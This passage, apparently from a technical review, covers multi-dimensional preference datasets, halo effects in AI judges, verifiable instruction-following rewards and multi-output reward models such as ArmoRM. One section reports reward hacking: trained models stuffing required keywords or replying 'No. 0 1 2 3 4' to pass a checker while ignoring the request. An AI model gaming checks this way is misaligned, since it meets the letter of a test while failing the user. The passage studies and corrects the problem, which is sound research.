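After training, the UltraFeedback models gave long, repetitive answers. Their answers averaged between 599 and 972 words, compared with 234 for the reference model. Between 88% and 97% of their answers repeated a four-word sequence, compared with 48% for the reference model. Tsoi and Dönmez generated all the answers again with settings that discourage repetition. The UltraFeedback models' answers became 59% shorter, and their scores rose by an average of 0.137 for helpfulness and 0.125 for the second dimension. The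 HelpSteer models' answers also became about half as long, but their scores barely changed.

The fairest comparison is with the reference model under the same settings, where it scored 0.442 on helpfulness and the trained UltraFeedback models scored between 0.543 and 0.556. Honesty rose slightly, from 0.535 to about 0.55, and instruction-following rose from 0.504 to between 0.536 and 0.549. Both now improved along with helpfulness at every weight, as expected from the correlations. Truthfulness still fell, from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574. It had a slightly lower correlation and a slightly higher conflict rate than the other two.

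The new settings changed the wording and content of the answers as well as their length, so the experiment can't show whether the answers improved or ArmoRM just gives repetitive answers lower scores. ArmoRM's training data included both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, so it is a poor independent check. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's scores correlate more strongly with length than human scores do, and that HelpSteer may avoid some of this by scoring verbosity separately.

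The paper presents this as a comparison of human and AI ratings, but the training setups differed too. The HelpSteer models started from Llama-2-7B and trained for 1,000 steps at each stage, while the UltraFeedback models started from Alpaca-7B and trained for 300 or 400. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Another experiment suggests that the extra length depended on the training pairs. Tsoi and Dönmez retrained the part of the system that judges instruction-following, using only the UltraFeedback pairs in which instruction-following and helpfulness favored different answers. At a helpfulness weight of 0.1, answers averaged 212 words, compared with 714 when they used all the pairs. When the two dimensions conflict, the answer that follows instructions better may often be the shorter one. The smaller set of pairs also differed in other ways, so Tsoi and Dönmez do not claim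 that conflict caused the change.

Tsoi and Dönmez found a clearer trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels the two separately, raising the helpfulness weight from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the average helpfulness reward from −0.22 to 4.75 and the harmfulness score from 2.53 to 11.97. An adjustable weight makes sense for such a pair, but training a new model for every setting takes a lot of compute. They tried using the trained model with the nearest weight instead, and also blending the two nearest models. On average across the two scores, blending came closer to a model trained at the chosen weight, but neither method matched one reliably.

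### Good answers or a general impression?

High correlations between the scores may mean that answers that are good in one respect tend to be good in the others. A capable model tends to write more accurate, clearer and more useful answers than a weak one. UltraFeedback includes answers from both Pythia-12B and the much stronger GPT-4, so its scores would correlate even if the judge rated each aspect perfectly.

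The other possibility is the *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression influences scores that should be separate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of this effect in human raters going back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. To avoid it, the paper has its AI judges assess one criterion at a time.

A direct way to tell the two apart is to change one quality of a text and see which scores change. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this with 18 kinds of edit. One summary in the study describes Josh, who wants to buy a tablet and will call his friend Brian about it. Adding spelling mistakes should lower the summary's score for grammar but not for how much information it contains. Changing "will call" to "will not call" should make it contradict the source without making it less fluent.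 Human annotators checked that the edits had the intended effects. The AI judges confused the criteria, including GPT-4, which scored the responses in UltraFeedback.

Hu and colleagues had become suspicious when GPT-3.5 scored summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency, because most of the correlations between its scores were significantly higher than those between human experts' scores for the same summaries. The quality of the summaries can't explain that difference, although random error in the human scores might explain part of it. GPT-3.5's written reasons were stronger evidence, because it sometimes brought in other criteria when explaining its fluency scores.

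*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria that popular AI judges used on Arena-Hard Auto, a chatbot benchmark. Correlations this high don't prove a halo effect, as Sunkavalli (2026) explains in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Students who organize an essay well often have good grammar too, so the scores for these skills should correlate even with a perfect rater.

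Sunkavalli had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, each on five skills. The raw correlations between a model's five scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. To look for a halo effect, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the skill's difficulty, then measured the correlations between the leftover errors. A positive correlation means that a judge that gives an essay a higher score than predicted for one skill, such as grammar, also tends to do so for another, such as argument. These correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

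Whether the models show a larger halo than people depends heavily on the comparison. Sunkavalli first compared them with trained human raters of English essays, who averaged 0.15, and the models narrowly passed the threshold for a larger halo. But the models and the people had scored different essays, in different languages and on different skills. When the models scored the same English essays as the people, on the same traits, the models showed the smaller halo. On one set of essays, the models' median was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. The human figures also rose sharply between the first calculation and the second, although the human scores were the same. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison was planned only after the first result was known.

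Six of the cheaper models scored the Portuguese essays again, this time with a separate request for each skill. The median correlation between leftover errors fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Since the essays were the same, about half of the original correlation came from producing all five scores together.

UltraFeedback already has this protection because GPT-4 scored each aspect in a separate request, whereas in HelpSteer one person gave each answer all five scores. This difference may be one reason helpfulness correlates less with truthfulness in UltraFeedback than with correctness in HelpSteer, though the definitions also differ.

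The agreement figures for HelpSteer2 allow a test for shared errors. If raters' errors about correctness were unrelated to their errors about helpfulness, those errors would limit how strongly the two scores could correlate. Agreement between raters was about 0.79 for both scores. If that is the reliability of one rater, the average of three would have a reliability of about 0.92, and with unrelated errors the two averages could correlate at no more than about 0.92. The actual correlation is 0.943. The calculation is approximate, but it suggests that raters who overrated an answer's correctness tended to overrate its helpfulness too. A halo effect would produce this pattern, and so would failing to notice a factual error, which the instructions count against both scores.

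Verbosity did not follow this pattern, although the same people scored it at the same time as the other attributes. High verbosity is neither good nor bad on HelpSteer's scale, so a rater who likes a response has no obvious reason to score its verbosity higher or lower. Of all the scores in these datasets, verbosity is the most likely to measure something separate from helpfulness.

### What a merged label hides

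Most developers who use UltraFeedback never train on the four scores separately. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the merged version used for the open chatbot Zephyr-7B. This version has about 61,100 training pairs and keeps only a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, used the four scores to show what one shared ranking can miss. They simulated users who each care about a single score. In one version of their dataset, UF-P-2, half of the users always choose the more helpful answer and half the more honest one. This version excludes pairs on which the two groups agree. An ordinary reward model predicted the users' choices correctly 49.8% of the time, as expected when a single score has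 to fit opposite rankings.

Their own method first estimates what a user cares about from a few of that user's choices, and it was correct about 75% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4's helpfulness and honesty scores differ by more than random error, since otherwise no model could predict from the text which answer would win on which score.

A later test in *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) was less encouraging. It spread the choices over many more pairs and kept some on which the two groups agreed. A single reward model shared by both groups was right on 74.5% of the agreed pairs and 49.9% of the disputed ones. Poddar and colleagues' method also fell to about 50% on the disputed pairs. Training a separate reward model for each group, with full knowledge of who belonged to which, raised overall accuracy from 61.8% to 64.5% with a 2-billion-parameter model and from 62.0% to 66.8%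 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The scores seem to differ in ways a model can learn, but the differences are subtle. Choi and colleagues suspect that small models miss fine differences of style between the answers.

This problem is easy to overlook in ordinary use. Helpfulness and honesty conflicted in about half of Choi and colleagues' test pairs, but they conflict in only 18% of the untied pairs in UltraFeedback as a whole. If its accuracy on each kind of pair stayed the same, a shared model would be right about 70% of the time, and that average would not show that it was guessing whenever the two dimensions disagreed.

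Merged labels can also favor one side when helpfulness and safety conflict, which none of the four scores was meant to measure. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, used three scorers to re-rank 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B and ArmoRM, agreed with the merged labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The third scorer, the part of ArmoRM that rates safety, agreed on only 45.2%. The study concludes that the labels reflect a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal standard of quality.

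With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that the safety scorer ranks answers differently from the other two, but not to show which of the two general-purpose models matches the labels better. Skywork's result is stronger evidence than ArmoRM's, because ArmoRM was trained on UltraFeedback and Skywork was not. The safety scorer's result is only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.033).

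That shortfall is weak evidence that UltraFeedback rewards unsafe answers, because the pairs were a random sample of mostly general-purpose requests, many of which probably raise no safety issue. On a question about vitamin D or a pop song, a safety score may reflect tone, length or noise. A better test would use only pairs in which people had judged one answer safer and the other more helpful, and count how often each ranked higher under the merged label.

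## Is instruction-following a matter of style or of content?

The claim that training on content and training on style give comparable results rests on an experiment that classed instruction-following as style. In *Multi-Preference Lambda-weighted Listwise DPO for Dynamic Preference Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four models, each on a single UltraFeedback score. In discussing the results, they describe helpfulness and honesty as "content-driven" and instruction-following and "fluency" as "stylistic", but don't explain why.

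UltraFeedback has no fluency score. Elsewhere, the paper lists the fourth dimension as truthfulness, so the "fluency" model was probably trained on truthfulness, which is clearly a content dimension. Instruction-following would then be the only possible style dimension in the experiment. If it isn't one, the experiment did not compare content with style.

### Arguments for and against the grouping

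Many instructions concern form. IFEval, the most popular test of precise instruction-following, uses 25 types of constraint on things such as length, keywords and output format. An answer on any topic can satisfy most of them. In UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 look for restrictions that were also mostly about form.

But UltraFeedback's instruction-following score also depends on whether the answer meets the goal of the request. In HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues treated coverage of the prompt as part of correctness. Some restrictions are also about content. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives the example of a request for 20 musical groups from the 2000s in random order. An answer that includes groups from the 2010s breaks the instruction by getting a fact wrong.

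Instruction-following also differs from a trait like verbosity because the behavior it requires depends on the request. A 30-word answer may be right for some users, but not for one who asked for 500 words. Training on verbosity shifts the length of every answer in the same direction, while training on instruction-following should teach the model to write short answers for some prompts and long ones for others.

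Tsoi and Dönmez's UltraFeedback correlations also don't support grouping helpfulness with honesty, apart from instruction-following. Helpfulness correlates slightly more strongly with instruction-following than with honesty, though a halo effect may have raised both correlations.

### One request and four ways to fail

Suppose a user asks how many electoral votes a candidate needs to become US president, and out of how many, and wants a friendly answer of at most 20 words. A good answer would be "Good question! A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win." The scoring instructions suggest that different failures would lower different scores:

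| Failure | Example | UltraFeedback scores that should fall | HelpSteer scores that should fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | A short, friendly answer that gives 250 out of 270 | Truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | Correctness, helpfulness |
| Too long | The right figures in 60 friendly words | Instruction-following, perhaps helpfulness | Helpfulness (verbosity rises) |
| Wrong tone | "270 of 538. Look it up next time." | Instruction-following | Probably helpfulness |
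| No answer | "Great question! Every vote matters, so enjoy election day!" | Instruction-following, helpfulness | Correctness, helpfulness |

On UltraFeedback's instruction-following scale, an answer gets a 3 if it meets either the goal or the restrictions but not both. The long answer and the empty one could therefore get the same score, although the long one has a fault of style and the empty one has no content. The answer with the wrong figures is harder to classify. The scale doesn't mention accuracy, but a judge could reasonably decide that an answer with the wrong numbers has missed the goal.

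### Instructions that a program can check

A short program can count the words in an answer, but it can't tell whether the answer is friendly. *VerIF* (2025) calls requirements of the first type "hard" constraints and those of the second type "soft" constraints. It uses code to check the hard ones, which are length, format and keywords, and a language model to judge everything else, including style.

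Hard constraints are useful in training because the checker can replace the reward model. The policy writes several answers to a prompt with $n$ constraints, the program checks each one, and the reward is the share satisfied:

$$r_{\text{check}}(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i(y),$$

where $v_i(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that meets three of four constraints earns 0.75. This is a form of *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which researchers also use for math problems with known answers.

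Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested how well the resulting skill transfers. They trained models on IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones, then tested them on IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with 58 other types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. To measure general answer quality, they used AlpacaEval 2. They also tried adding a reward model, which gave a bonus to answers that satisfied a constraint and scored well overall, and a penalty to those that satisfied one but scored poorly. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model:

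| Test | Before | Checker only | Checker and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraint types used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (unseen constraint types) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The skill transferred, since the IFBench score rose by 19 points. On constraints about individual words, the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. But AlpacaEval 2 fell by 12 points, while scores for math and general knowledge fell by only one or two. Adding the reward model recovered most of the lost quality but erased most of the gain on unseen constraints.

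Transfer was also limited within a single constraint type. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did consistently worse than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked about as well or better.

The same checkers can produce preference pairs for DPO, in which the preferred answer meets every constraint and the rejected answer breaks at least one. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Reinforcement learning scored 89.7 on IFEval and 30.6 on IFBench, while DPO scored 79.7 and 29.3. Pairs were also hard to build because the five models that supplied the answers met every constraint only 6% to 26% of the time, and they mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts.

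### What happens to the rest of the answer

One of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts is a problem about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and the response must have at least 972 words and include several unrelated keywords. A model trained too hard on the checker's reward kept repeating the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in five setups, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer met the request, ignoring the added constraints. Training on the checker's reward raised the average share of IFBench prompts answered correctly from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered average quality from 4.51 to 2.96.

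Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because an answer written under an awkward constraint will often be worse. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had satisfied the constraints before training, so it had already been able to write better answers within the same limits. The judge may have marked some answers down for being short, because its instructions reward depth.

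The problem also appears in much larger models. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question, and its answer scored 9.33 for quality. When they added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00. Among the leading models they tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers.

Yoon and colleagues explain what the checker misses with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$ with constraints $c$, the log probability of an answer $y$ is

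$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so only the first two matter when choosing between answers. The first measures whether the answer satisfies the constraints, which is what the program checks. The second measures how plausible the answer is for the request without the constraints, and the program's reward does not include it.

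Rewarding that plausibility directly did not work. The smallest model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, instead rewards answers whose probability falls within a range. To set the range, the reference model answers each prompt before training, once with the constraints and once without them. The method then measures how probable each answer is, per token, given the request alone, and uses the two values as the limits. During training, an answer that satisfies at least one constraint gets a bonus of 0.1 if its probability is within the range. If its probability is below the range, the answer keeps only the checker's reward, and if it is above, the answer gets no reward.

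With CALIF, the share of IFBench prompts handled correctly rose to 34.6%, about 10 points lower than with the checker alone, and quality stayed at 4.59. Yoon and colleagues also used three other benchmarks with broader written criteria, making 45 comparisons with the original models. CALIF improved results in 40 of them, and the checker alone did so in 14.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, put content into the reward directly. Their prompts ask for a document on a given topic and state what each section must cover, along with requirements such as language or keyword counts. A program checks some requirements and a language model judges the others. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this data and on Pyatkin and colleagues' data, then compared the changes in its scores, in percentage points:

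| Test | Checker-only data | LIFT data |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT's own benchmark | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Each dataset mainly improved results on tests similar to it. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which resemble neither dataset, the differences are too small to show that training on the LIFT data improves instruction-following much more in general. The answers themselves differed more clearly. With the checker-only data, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390, and some answers contained little but the required keywords. Goldstein and colleagues did not see this with their own data, even in a version with prompts formatted like the checker-only ones.

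Written criteria can't capture everything people value either. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict real choices in seven fields, such as which code changes projects accepted and which stories readers liked. In every field, written criteria judged by a language model improved predictions over programs alone, and a model trained directly on the texts and choices predicted better than both. The results suggest that an answer can meet every stated requirement and still not be the one people prefer, although these choices were not tests of instruction-following.

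### Can reward models spot a broken instruction?

Most preference training relies on reward models or AI judges instead of checkers, so it matters whether these models and judges detect violations. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 160 prompts with constraints such as answering without the letter "u". Each prompt came with one answer that obeyed the constraint and three that broke it, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.3%, and many other leading reward models scored between 35% and 50%. The same Skywork model scored 98.4% at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones.

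Results were worse on more complicated instructions. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, collected 842 instructions with an average of more than five constraints each, and had people check most of the answers. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well each model's ranking of the answers matched the human ranking. The Skywork model was again the best dedicated reward model, but it scored only 0.133, which means it put about 57% of pairs in the right order, assuming no ties. Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model asked to compare the answers, scored 0.513.

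A checklist of the constraints helped the judges. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609 with one, compared with 0.755 for people doing the same task. Judges were generally better at checking numerical and format constraints than constraints on style or on the situation an answer should suit.

Neither benchmark tests cases where the answer that breaks the instruction is also better written. Malik and colleagues checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not made the correct answer worse. Wen and colleagues took all the answers to each instruction from a single model and removed pairs in which the violating answer had better style, format or writing. These choices isolate instruction-following, but they remove the cases most likely to mislead a reward model. The guidance for AI judges in *Beyond Rubrics* warns against ignoring a violation because an answer looks "comprehensive or polished", which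 suggests that the problem occurs but does not show how often. If reward models do overrate polished answers that break instructions, their accuracy in ordinary use will be lower than these benchmarks indicate.

### Which parts behave like style?

Requirements about length, keywords, letter case and layout behave most like style. A program can check them without judging whether the answer is true or useful, and training can improve compliance with them while the content gets worse. Compliance can also vary separately from content in strong models. On LIFT's benchmark, every leading model scored nearly perfectly on content requirements, but scores for code snippets ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

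The goal of a request and any facts it asks for are more like content than style, because achieving the goal and supplying the facts require knowledge of the subject. Tone is a matter of style, but a program can't check it as it can a word limit, so AI judges have to assess it, and they are less reliable on tone.

UltraFeedback's instruction-following score combines content and style, in proportions that depend on the prompt. A model trained on it learns partly from answers that missed the point and partly from answers in the wrong format, so Sun and colleagues' experiment can't show what training on style alone would do. Training on HelpSteer's verbosity score would be a cleaner test, as would training on separate scores for an instruction's goal and its restrictions.

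## How do reward models keep several dimensions apart?

If developers average a dataset's separate ratings before training a reward model, the model never learns how the dimensions differ. To keep the dimensions separate, they can train a reward model with one output per dimension, or have a language model score each dimension from a written description. They usually still combine the scores into one number afterward.

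Calling an output "honesty" doesn't guarantee that it measures honesty, since it may simply track general quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a two-part check for automatic judges that also suits reward models. Let $J(x)$ be the verdict on answer $x$ for one criterion, and let $T$ be an edit to the answer. They measure

$$S=\Pr[J(x)=J(Tx)]\ \text{ for edits that leave the criterion unchanged,}$$

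$$R=\Pr[J(x)\neq J(Tx)]\ \text{ for edits that change it.}$$

Both $R$ and $S$ should be close to 1. In the long election reply, correcting the number of electors from 270 to 538 should raise a truthfulness score and leave a verbosity score unchanged. A high $S$ is of little use by itself, because a judge that gives every answer the same verdict has $S=1$ and $R=0$.

### One score trained on averaged ratings

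UltraRM, the reward model that Cui and colleagues built from UltraFeedback, has a single output. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, averaged GPT-4's four aspect scores for each answer, and trained on the resulting pairs together with three public datasets of human preferences. In a second version, they replaced the averages with the overall scores that GPT-4 gave when it wrote feedback. A third used the averages but left out the public datasets. The table shows how often each version predicted people's choices correctly:

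| Training data | Anthropic Helpful | OpenAI WebGPT | OpenAI Summarization | Stanford SHP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged aspects and public data | 71.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| Overall scores and public data | 71.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 73.6% | 69.9% |
| Averaged aspects only | 66.7% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 66.8% |

Most of the gap between the first two versions comes from WebGPT, the only one of the four datasets that Cui and colleagues did not use in training. On the other three datasets, the human preferences in the training data may have hidden any weakness in the overall scores.

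Cui and colleagues offer two explanations. Rating each aspect separately may be more precise than giving one overall grade, or seeing all four answers together may have made GPT-4 more consistent. The overall scores differed in both respects and also used a different scale, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. A fair test would also collect overall scores for four answers together and aspect scores for one answer at a time.

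UltraRM has no separate honesty output, so researchers can only test it by changing one quality of an answer and seeing whether the total score changes. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) produce training data similarly in *RMBOOST*. A language model writes an answer, then a second version that is deliberately better or worse in named respects, such as a summary with poorer coverage and accuracy. They argue that AI judges make many of their labeling errors when weighing several aspects at once, and that this method avoids the problem because the better answer is known in advance. They trained single-score models, but pairs of answers that differ in only one aspect would be useful for training and testing separate outputs.

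### One output for each attribute

The HelpSteer2 reward models predict all five attributes. At the end of an answer, the language model's final layer holds a long list of numbers, $h$, that represents the prompt and the answer. Wang and colleagues added a layer with one set of weights $w_k$ for each attribute $k$, and trained the model to bring its predictions close to the human ratings $s_k$:

$$r_k=w_k^{\top}h,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}(r_k-s_k)^2.$$

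If raters gave an answer a 3 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.5, that attribute adds 0.25 to the loss. Unlike Bradley–Terry training, this regression uses the level of each rating as well as the order of the answers.

On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, a 340-billion-parameter model trained this way picked the better answer 92.0% of the time, and a 70-billion-parameter one did so 88.8% of the time. When Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five attributes, it scored only 66.1%, so the five outputs alone can't explain the higher scores.

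Wang and colleagues argue that a verbosity output helps the model distinguish length from quality. But the helpfulness output still has to fit the helpfulness ratings, so if raters favored long answers, it will score them higher too. In HelpSteer2, the verbosity and helpfulness ratings are almost unrelated, which may be part of the reason the model can distinguish length from quality.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HELPSTEER2-PREFERENCE*, tested regression against Bradley–Terry training on the same prompts and answers. The HelpSteer2 raters had also compared the two answers to each prompt and said whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained. The researchers tried several ways of using the strength of preference, and the best was to multiply the usual loss by a number $m$ from 1 to 3:

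$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-\,m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A "much better" pair then counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. All the models below started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
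| Bradley–Terry, scaled by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

Regression and Bradley–Terry training performed about equally well once both used all the information in the labels, with a gap of 0.3 points, or roughly nine RewardBench prompts. Using one after the other worked slightly better, and extrapolating the second stage's changes further raised the result to 94.1%. Helpfulness scores and preference labels carry different information. When both answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

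Predicting four extra attributes did not make the model better at choosing answers, though it may make the scores easier to interpret. Regression scores stay close to the raters' scale, which runs from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), so developers can discard training examples that score below a fixed standard. The best Bradley–Terry model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, so developers have no comparable scale for setting a cutoff.

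RewardBench tests which answer a reward model scores higher overall, so a high result doesn't show that the model's correctness output measures correctness. That would require the correctness output to predict correctness ratings better than the helpfulness output does. In HelpSteer2, the helpfulness and correctness ratings are nearly identical, so any difference would be small.

### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

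*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs drawn from eight datasets. They include the five HelpSteer attributes, UltraFeedback's four aspects and overall score, a safety label and five scores for code. The researchers converted every rating to a scale from 0 to 1. They kept HelpSteer's helpfulness and UltraFeedback's helpfulness as separate outputs because people rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, under different instructions. Each example trains only the outputs it has labels for.

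Wang, Xiong and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model already trained on ordinary comparisons, froze it, and fitted only the final layer. This took so little compute that it could run on a CPU. Each output is a separate regression on the same fixed features, so adding a verbosity output can't change the weights for helpfulness.

Most of the outputs turned out to rise with verbosity, so ArmoRM subtracts some of the verbosity score from each:

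$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

The researchers chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. The correction works on average over the whole dataset but can be too strong or too weak for a given prompt.

A small neural network called the *gate* then combines the corrected scores. It receives only the representation of the prompt and produces weights $g_i(x)$ that are never negative and add up to one. The final score is

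$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r_i'(x,y).$$

The gate is meant to give safety a large weight for prompts that could lead to a dangerous answer and very little weight for prompts about algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets and kept everything else fixed.

Here is how the calculation might go for the two election replies, with invented numbers and only two outputs besides verbosity. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.1 for honesty:

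| | Short, honest reply | Long, wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Honesty | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Verbosity | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Corrected helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Corrected honesty | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Total with equal weights, uncorrected | 0.450 | 0.525 |
| Total with equal weights, corrected | 0.410 | 0.365 |
| Total with 80% on helpfulness, corrected | 0.308 | 0.392 |

With equal weights, the correction changes the winner from the long reply to the short one. If the gate puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the long reply wins again. A reader can see why from the separate scores, but could not from a single output.

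The gate's weights are harder to interpret. If two outputs rank answers almost identically, moving weight from one to the other hardly affects the result, so a large weight on correctness and a small one on helpfulness may mean little. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) averages five outputs instead of using a gate, so each contributes a fifth of its score to the total. This makes each output's contribution easy to calculate, but an output with a misleading name would get the same weight as the others.

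ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for a Bradley–Terry model with the same backbone. Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit the multi-objective design and the gate. But these additions were also trained on a large amount of rating and preference data, including 80,000 pairs from a dataset of graded math solutions. The extra data could account for some of the rise in accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning questions, from 86.4% to 97.3%.

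More recent tests are less favorable to ArmoRM. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared many reward models on five benchmarks. ArmoRM averaged 62.3%, and FsfairX, the single-score model that supplied its backbone, averaged 64.3%. ArmoRM did better on RewardBench 2 and worse on most of the others. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiment, a language model trained with ArmoRM scored 71.5 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and the same model trained with FsfairX scored 73.6.

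### Do ArmoRM's outputs match their names?

Tsoi and Dönmez's correlations, described earlier, come from ArmoRM's own outputs and are the most direct evidence. Helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.981 in the outputs but only 0.853 in the HelpSteer ratings that ArmoRM learned from. Helpfulness also correlated more strongly with coherence, and with UltraFeedback's honesty, in the outputs than in the ratings.

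The outputs therefore seem less distinct than the ratings the model was fitted to. Part of the increase in correlation is probably harmless, since random errors lower the correlation between ratings and a fitted model smooths those errors out. The answers also came from different models. But the frozen backbone had learned to predict one overall preference, so its features may describe general quality better than specific dimensions. Verbosity is again the exception, because its output correlated only weakly with helpfulness.

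Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the internals of ArmoRM with those of a single-score model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Nadaf sorted about 700 RewardBench pairs into groups for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, then found the ten internal components of each model that contributed most to the score in each group. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the groups' lists overlapped by 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork and by 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. ArmoRM therefore seems to use different components for different kinds of comparison.

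This is some evidence of specialization, but it has two serious limits. First, Nadaf's software by default uses the average of ArmoRM's 19 outputs as its score, so the overlaps probably describe the overall score rather than any named output. Second, a component's large contribution doesn't mean that the score depends on it. Nadaf checked this by swapping each component's activity between the preferred and rejected answers, using one pair for each of three dimensions. The components with the largest contributions were generally not the ones whose swap changed the score most. The average rank correlation between contribution and swap effect was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

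DRM, a model by Wang, He and colleagues, learned from the same ratings as ArmoRM and uses the same frozen backbone. It refines random noise into 19 scores. Repeating this gives a spread of plausible scores instead of one estimate. The spread reflects real disagreement, since individual HelpSteer2 raters differed by at least two points on helpfulness for 43% of answers.

Wang, He and colleagues compared these spreads with the individual human ratings. The average distance, where lower is better, was 0.804 for helpfulness and 0.846 for correctness, compared with 1.032 and 0.995 for a baseline that predicted a single value. Each output fits its own ratings, but they do not report whether the helpfulness output fits the correctness ratings just as well. The two outputs behaved very similarly when raters disagreed by two points or more, with several separate peaks in 55.5% of the helpfulness spreads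 and 54.7% of the correctness spreads.

Separate outputs could also be useful even if they don't measure distinct qualities. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one output for overall preference and several for individual attributes on a shared backbone. Its theoretical argument assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, rise with overall preference, so the expected benefit depends on what the attributes have in common.

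### Judges that score written criteria

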